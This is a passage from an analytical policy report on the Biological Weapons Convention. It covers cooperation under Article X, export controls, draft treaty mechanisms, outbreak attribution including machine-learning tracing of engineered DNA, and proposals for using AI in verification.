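The ratio is a poor measure of unmet need. Some governments do not want to advertise their weaknesses, and others post requests too vague for a donor to answer. Most cooperation takes place outside the treaty's channels. No interviewee could name a partnership that began through the database, and several people who had served on donor delegations knew of no replies to their offers. Countries often ask the ISU to find them a partner instead. This reportedly works, but the database does not record these successes.

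A separate series of national reports on Article X adds little. By 2024, there were 39 reports from 12 states parties and the European Union, plus one international partnership. Many interviewees did not read these reports regularly, or at all.

The dispute matters for compliance because a country can't show it meets a standard that nobody has set. Donors point to the volume of their projects, and recipients to requests that remain open. Shearer and colleagues argue that compliance cannot depend on meeting every request, because demand will always exceed supply and, in the extreme case, a single unmet request would put all states parties in breach.

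This argument defeats the extreme standard but not the milder ones that a recipient might propose. Article X limits the duty to contribute to scientific development to parties "in a position to do so", so a rich country's failure to contribute need not put a poor one in breach. States parties could also require donors to answer requests within a fixed time and explain any refusals. The opposite standard, under which donors comply by doing whatever they see fit, is no more useful than the extreme one, because nobody could fail it. Shearer and colleagues call for a focused scope and a clear standard, which any later assessment of compliance would also need.

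### Export controls and sanctions

Interviewees from every region and income group broadly supported export controls. Several, including some from non-aligned countries, thought controls can make cooperation easier, because a supplier is more willing to ship equipment to a laboratory that has shown it can handle the risks. One said the Australia Group of exporting countries had in effect set the world standard, so importers know in advance what suppliers expect.

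The complaint is mainly about how governments use export controls. An exporter can cite dual-use risk to refuse almost any sensitive item, and an importer who never learns the reason for a refusal cannot contest it or fix the problem. Some delegations therefore want export rules under the treaty, or a body that could rule on refusals. Opponents reply that Articles III and IV make each government responsible for preventing misuse, and that a body working by consensus could weaken national safeguards.

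Sanctions can also deter sales of medical and humanitarian goods, even though they usually exempt them, because a company may decide that a small sale is not worth the paperwork or the risk of offending a government. Official figures on refusals don't include these cases because nobody applies for a licence.

Shearer and colleagues conclude that blocked transfers appear to be the exception. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, since it relies on figures from the United Kingdom and the United States, two of the exporters under criticism. They admit that a small share of a large exporter's trade could be a large share of a poor country's imports, or include the one machine a laboratory needs. They also had only public statements as evidence for Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, the countries that complain most.

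The Center proposes studying the recurring barriers and using Article V consultations, rather than setting up a court for individual refusals. Exporters could accept this more easily, but it would do little for an importer refused a licence unless exporters also agreed to give reasons.

The October 2025 draft includes the passages from earlier Review Conferences that each side prefers, one after the other. The first says states parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes, and the second calls for effective national export controls. In August 2026, delegates provisionally agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions after the facilitators, India and Norway, rewrote it to refer to such earlier understandings. Guthrie reported that one of the paragraph's two sub-paragraphs remained open, and NTI described transfer controls as still deeply contested after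 the session.

### The Center's three pillars and the draft mechanism

Shearer and colleagues sorted cooperation into three "pillars" to help the Working Group design the planned Article X mechanism. Each pillar has its own type of activity, role for the mechanism and source of funding.

| | Pillar 1 | Pillar 2 | Pillar 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Work against deliberate threats, such as national laws, laboratory security and attack preparedness | Wider health work that also helps against attacks, such as disease surveillance and laboratory safety | Work outside the treaty's scope, such as commercial biotechnology |
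| Role of the mechanism | Choose and oversee projects | Match requests with offers | Pass on information about outside opportunities |
| Money | Compulsory dues, with voluntary additions | Voluntary gifts, which donors may earmark | Outside sources only |

Under the first pillar, which contains the boldest proposal, states parties would agree by consensus on a short list of core activities and pay for them through their regular dues. Every country would contribute something, which would give Article X a minimum standard, and no government would have to fund work it had not approved. Countries that receive aid and struggle to pay could spend their share on their own projects instead. The second pillar leaves donors free to choose, and the third avoids duplicating the work of bodies such as the World Health Organization.

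The framework addresses donors' concerns better than recipients'. Much of what poorer countries request, including technology for economic development, would fall into the second or third pillar, which no country has to fund. The boundaries between pillars are also uncertain, as Shearer and colleagues concede, because a laboratory that can identify a natural outbreak can also help identify an attack. Countries would have a financial reason to argue over which pillar a project belonged in.

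The chair's October 2025 draft instead proposed that a Steering Group of 20 states parties select projects, which all states parties would then approve as a single package in an Advisory Group at their annual meeting. A voluntary fund would pay for the projects, while regular dues would cover the Steering Group's four-day annual meeting. The fund's purposes would range from supporting national laws to helping countries benefit from biotechnology, without the Center's division between core and wider work.

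The funding talks had moved away from the Center's first pillar. India recalled in August 2026 that they had begun with compulsory contributions and switched to voluntary ones in search of consensus. The October draft retains part of the earlier idea by letting countries base their voluntary contributions on the UN scale of dues. It also encourages recipients to pay 5 or 10 per cent of a project's cost, depending on their circumstances, whereas the Center would have let countries in difficulty keep their dues for their own needs.

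Both designs include matchmaking and better records. Recipients would file a final report on each project in the database, which would begin to fill the gap that the Center's interviewees described. The draft also leaves other cooperation arrangements unchanged, which addresses some donors' fear that a treaty mechanism would become a bottleneck for projects they already run.

If the Advisory Group works by consensus, which delegates had not yet decided, one objection to the single package could still hold up a whole year's projects. The fund could also run short, since the Netherlands warned in August that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the European Union could not pay in.

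## Attribution, biotechnology and AI

Governments learn something about a country's biological work in ordinary times from declarations and cooperation. After a suspicious outbreak, they need different evidence for attribution, which means determining whether someone caused the outbreak and, if so, who. Attribution supports the treaty mainly through deterrence, since a government that expects others to trace an attack has more reason not to prepare one. It does much less for the ban on developing and stockpiling weapons, because a secret programme that never releases anything leaves no outbreak to trace.

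### Three questions after an outbreak

Investigators face three questions, and the evidence that answers one may not help with the next.

| Question | Evidence that can help | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Was it deliberate? | The pattern, place and timing of cases; signs of genetic engineering | Engineered organisms can escape by accident, and attackers can use natural ones |
| Where did the agent come from? | Comparison with known strains and laboratory designs | Who else had the same material |
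| Who is responsible? | Intelligence, witnesses, records and forensics together | Whether a government ordered the release or knew of it |

*The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020), which lists the Center's director, Tom Inglesby, as the last of its 18 authors, uses past outbreaks to show that source, cause and intent are separate questions. The strain behind the 1977 influenza pandemic closely resembled samples from the 1950s, which suggests that human activity released it but doesn't show how. In 2007 investigators traced an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain to a leaking pipe at a research institute and found no hostile intent. In Oregon in 1984, the Rajneeshee cult gave 751 people food poisoning with *Salmonella*. Officials established that this was deliberate only about a year later, when the group was breaking up and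 members began to talk.

Lewis and colleagues sort the evidence for attribution into context, intelligence and technical forensics. An outbreak during a war casts suspicion on the enemy, while one near a laboratory that works on the same germ suggests an accident. Both inferences are weak without support from informers, intercepted messages or analysis of the organism itself.

### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

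The treaty has no investigators of its own, but any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The General Assembly set up this mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. The Secretary-General can act without a Council vote, so permanent members can't veto these investigations, though they can veto those under Article VI.

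The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons has no permanent inspectors. It relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate, and its teams need access to the site, which usually depends on whoever controls the territory. Its best-known investigation, in Syria in 2013, concerned chemical weapons. The team's mandate was to determine whether they had been used, but not who had used them. A biological investigation with the same mandate would leave governments to determine who was responsible.

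Governments have been building a network of trusted laboratories to support such investigations. Lewis and colleagues reported in 2020 that laboratories still varied in how well they detected genetic modification. This is a serious weakness in a dispute between states, because an accused government can cite a single dissenting laboratory to reject the findings of the others.

The mechanism also covers only alleged use, so it can't examine a suspected weapons programme. This is one reason Guthrie suggested the Geneva Protocol as an alternative forum. Investigations and the scientific advice they need would fit within the Protocol. The Protocol also has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance a science mechanism against one for cooperation.

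### Tracing engineered DNA

Microbial forensics compares the organism behind an outbreak with samples and records from elsewhere. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it helped the FBI identify a suspected laboratory of origin and a suspected perpetrator. The suspect died in 2008, before the evidence could be tested at trial.

If someone has engineered the organism, investigators must also detect the engineering and then trace it to its designer. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) also distinguishes these two tasks. Tracing is possible because there are many ways to engineer the same trait, and designers choose different genetic parts and ways of joining them depending on their training, habits and resources. Lewis and colleagues call the resulting pattern a "methodological signature". A machine-learning program learns these patterns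 from the DNA sequences of known laboratories, then estimates which laboratory most probably designed a new sequence.

The first demonstration, in late 2018, identified the right laboratory 48 per cent of the time. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a program on sequences from Addgene, a repository to which laboratories in 37 countries had submitted about 70,000 plasmids. Plasmids are small DNA molecules that researchers use to carry genes. The program picked the right laboratory from more than 1,000 candidates 70 per cent of the time. It also estimated its own uncertainty, traced links between research groups and predicted the country of origin. Alley co-wrote the paper with Inglesby, so its favourable account of the method comes partly from someone who helped develop it.

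In later work, Spirgel, Comolli and Guido (2023), in *A Machine Learning Method for Genome Engineering Design Tool Attribution*, tried to identify the software used to design a piece of DNA, since design programs can leave signatures too. This could narrow a search, but many laboratories may use the same program.

### Why a shortlist is not proof

At 70 per cent accuracy, the program identifies the wrong laboratory in three cases out of ten. It achieved this accuracy on sequences from scientists who had published them openly and had no reason to hide. Lewis and colleagues warn that an attacker might disguise its work or imitate someone else's, and that nobody knows how well the method would work in such cases.

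A program that chooses among laboratories in a public repository also can't identify one that has never contributed to it, and a secret military laboratory is among the least likely contributors. If investigators run the program on a natural germ, it may even attribute the germ's design to a laboratory.

Even if the program correctly identifies the designer, the laboratory that made an organism may have had nothing to do with its release, because scientists publish their designs and send one another samples. Investigators can begin their inquiries with a shortlist of laboratories, but they would still need shipping records, witnesses or intelligence to find out who had access to the organism.

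Lewis and colleagues accept most of these limits and present the method as one forensic tool among several. They still expect it to deter attacks, because an attacker must do extra work to evade it and can't be sure of success. They also point out that forensic research has few offensive uses, so it should alarm other governments less than most biodefense work does. Deterrence also depends on what governments do with a finding. Russia's 2022 allegations about laboratories in Ukraine showed that an accuser can keep repeating a claim regardless of the records. An accused government could also reject a forensic result, though public, well-tested methods would make that harder. The paper mentions the treaty only as background and doesn't propose a forensic body under it.

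### The Center's case for involving scientists

Forensics is used after a release, but the Center's statements to treaty meetings have put more emphasis on the people who might notice a problem earlier. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2017) told states parties that they could not keep people from obtaining most dangerous pathogens or the equipment to manipulate them. Much research also happens outside government control. Responsibility therefore often falls to scientists, and the Center wanted states parties to educate them about the treaty and involve them in the treaty's work. It also suggested that a properly funded ISU could identify and report on advances in the life sciences.

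A year later Inglesby called scientists "the first line of defense" against deliberate misuse, as the Center reports in *In statement to BWC, Center for Health Security says formal engagement* (2018). The Center had just held its first Global Forum on Scientific Advances Important to the BWC, a one-day meeting in Geneva between delegates and researchers that it planned to repeat every year. That August, Gronvall had presented a paper on gene editing and DNA synthesis to the treaty's technical meeting. Her April 2022 statement, *The Preparatory Committee for the 9th Review Conference* (2022), argued that scientists must understand the security implications of their work.

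The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which the Center helped to write, are the most concrete product of this approach. China and Pakistan proposed a model code of conduct for biologists in August 2018 and submitted the finished guidelines to states parties in November 2021, with Brazil as co-sponsor. The ten principles cover topics that include respect for the law, training, publication and the duties of institutions. The guidelines are voluntary, and institutions can adapt them to their own codes. The Center urged the Ninth Review Conference to endorse them, as it reported in *Center for Health Security Experts Attend Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022).

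The case for involving scientists is strongest for universities and companies, where a colleague may see a risky experiment long before an official does. It is weaker for a state weapons programme, which can choose its staff, swear them to secrecy and tell them that the work is defensive. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons after joining the treaty. Whistleblowers are a valuable source for attribution, and a code of conduct might encourage a scientist in such a programme to speak out, but the code offers whistleblowers no protection.

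### The proposed science and technology mechanism

The treaty has no permanent body to assess new science. Review Conferences are supposed to consider scientific developments under Article XII, but they meet only about every five years. Outside organizations have long pressed for more regular reviews of the science. The International Science Council (2025) called for a dedicated advisory body, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a simulated meeting of one. For the simulation, experts from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste for two days in February 2024 to discuss the risks and benefits of AI.

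The BWC Working Group chair's draft of October 2025 would create a mechanism with three parts:

- a Review Group open to all states parties, which would meet for four days a year
- a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts drawn from that group, which would meet for six days a year
- temporary working groups for narrow technical questions

Governments would nominate the experts, who would serve in a personal capacity. The Review Conference would choose the broad themes by consensus, and the mechanism could then propose specific topics. It would advise on risks, benefits, education and codes of conduct, but would not make policy decisions.

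The mechanism would meet much of the Center's request for regular scientific advice. In 2017 the Center imagined the ISU reporting on advances itself, whereas the draft gives that work to outside experts, supported by the ISU. Governments would nominate these experts, whereas the Center invited the scientists to its own forum. Government nomination gives experts more standing with delegates, but it also lets a government send someone who will defend its position. In August 2026 delegates discussed what to do about experts who hide a conflict of interest and found no answer. Guthrie, who has served on such committees, thinks the risk to a scientist's reputation is a deterrent.

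The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 people who serve in a personal capacity. Speakers at a Geneva event that UNIDIR (2026) co-hosted recommended that such bodies record dissenting views openly. Their recommendation is relevant to whether the new bodies must work by consensus, a question the Working Group's chair set aside in August. If they must, one expert could block a finding that an emerging technology is dangerous. A report with a recorded dissent would be more useful to a delegate than no report.

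Many other details are close to settled. According to CBW Events, which publishes Guthrie's reports, delegates agreed in February 2026 to cap the committee at 25 members and to pay for its experts out of regular dues. In August they provisionally agreed that the Review Group would report every year and compile its findings for each Review Conference.

Staffing and delays could still be problems. The October draft's annex on the cooperation mechanism gives the mechanism three dedicated ISU posts, but the main text creates only three new posts for all of the unit's added duties, including the mechanism. The chair told delegates in August that they might need to find ways for the Tenth Review Conference to put decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise some could wait until the Eleventh in 2032.

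### AI as a threat the treaty already covers

The treaty already covers biological weapons designed with AI, so states parties don't need to amend it for that purpose. Article I applies to biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus designed by a computer model falls under the same prohibition as one found in nature.

It is less clear whether governments can apply the rule. The Working Group's chair opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them. In December, Guterres told the group that new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash", as Hürriyet Daily News reported. Lists of known pathogens are less useful against new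 ones, and wider access adds people and companies that the treaty binds only indirectly, through the national laws that Article IV requires.

Most practical safeguards against AI misuse therefore belong to national policy or industry. UNIDIR describes an index from the American research organization RAND that grades the risk of AI tools for biology, and open-source software that helps DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. Inglesby and other Center scholars have also proposed that governments require safety tests of powerful biological AI models. Such a requirement could help a country carry out Article IV, but it is not a plan for strengthening the treaty.

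### AI for reading declarations

The Center's 2024 study of the annual declarations considered a more modest use of AI. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that machine learning could find trends and show what had changed since a country's previous submission. They had three cautions:

- There may be too few declarations to train a model.
- Governments may not let outside services process restricted files.
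- An unofficial translation can change a few words and make a lawful activity look like a breach.

The caution about scarce data applies less than it did, because current language models are trained on vast amounts of text and can compare two declarations without being trained on thousands of others. Scarcity still matters for judging whether an entry is unusual, since the forms offer few examples of normal practice and almost no confirmed violations.

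Restricted files are a harder problem, because a model that works only on public declarations would miss most declarations. The ISU could run a model on its own computers instead of using outside services, but it would need money, skilled staff and the consent of the governments concerned. It would also need a clear limit on its task. The "factual information" that the October draft would let the ISU compile might cover a list of changes but probably not a warning that a laboratory looks suspicious.

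AI could also help officials write declarations, which would ease the burden on small ministries. But an official who lets a program fill in the forms from old documents may never make the telephone calls through which other officials learned about biological work in their own country.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was striking because the United States had opposed a binding protocol since 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that NTI welcomed the announcement and Russia called the idea "brilliant". The United States then encouraged other countries to join the effort during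 a UN committee meeting, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

Details were scarce. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by an observer with 29 years of treaty meetings behind him, found no working paper or fact sheet to explain the proposal. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a side event in Geneva. He listed ways in which AI could help the treaty:

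- prepare and improve declarations
- flag potentially problematic research
- monitor supply chains and detect incidents early
- support investigations, including attribution
- improve the screening of DNA orders

These mainly aid national implementation and transparency. DiNanno didn't mention AI when he discussed verification itself in his closing remarks. He called for new thinking on "how to increase assurance of compliance". The event's title also included "assurance", a word the Center uses too, but nothing in The Trench's account links the speech to the Center's work. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

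The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can't create a verification regime that states parties haven't agreed to, though it can help them collect and compare information. Early research includes VERIBIO, a project in which two universities in Hamburg are testing whether AI can monitor an industrial fermentation without revealing trade secrets. The model learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and raises an alarm if the process departs from it, which might mean that someone has substituted a harmful strain. But the monitor could be installed only if the host were willing or a binding agreement allowed it.

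False alarms would be a problem even for an accurate system. If it monitored 10,000 laboratories, only one of which did prohibited work, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one true one. Human investigators would have to sort through the alarms and judge intent themselves, and each inquiry could look like an accusation against a government.

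Trust may be harder to obtain than accuracy. Fluegel thinks the proposal's value lies in the political attention it brought, and he suggests that exporting American AI tools to poorer countries could keep Washington interested. That might work for declarations and cooperation, but American ownership would be a handicap for verification, because governments that distrust the United States would have little reason to accept findings from its software. They would at least want to inspect the system and test it on their own cases.

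The proposed group on compliance and verification could take up these questions, since its mandate in the October draft includes considering scientific developments that might make new verification measures possible. Fluegel had urged delegates to use the December 2025 session to secure an American commitment. By August 2026 American delegates were again questioning whether any verification arrangement should be legally binding.
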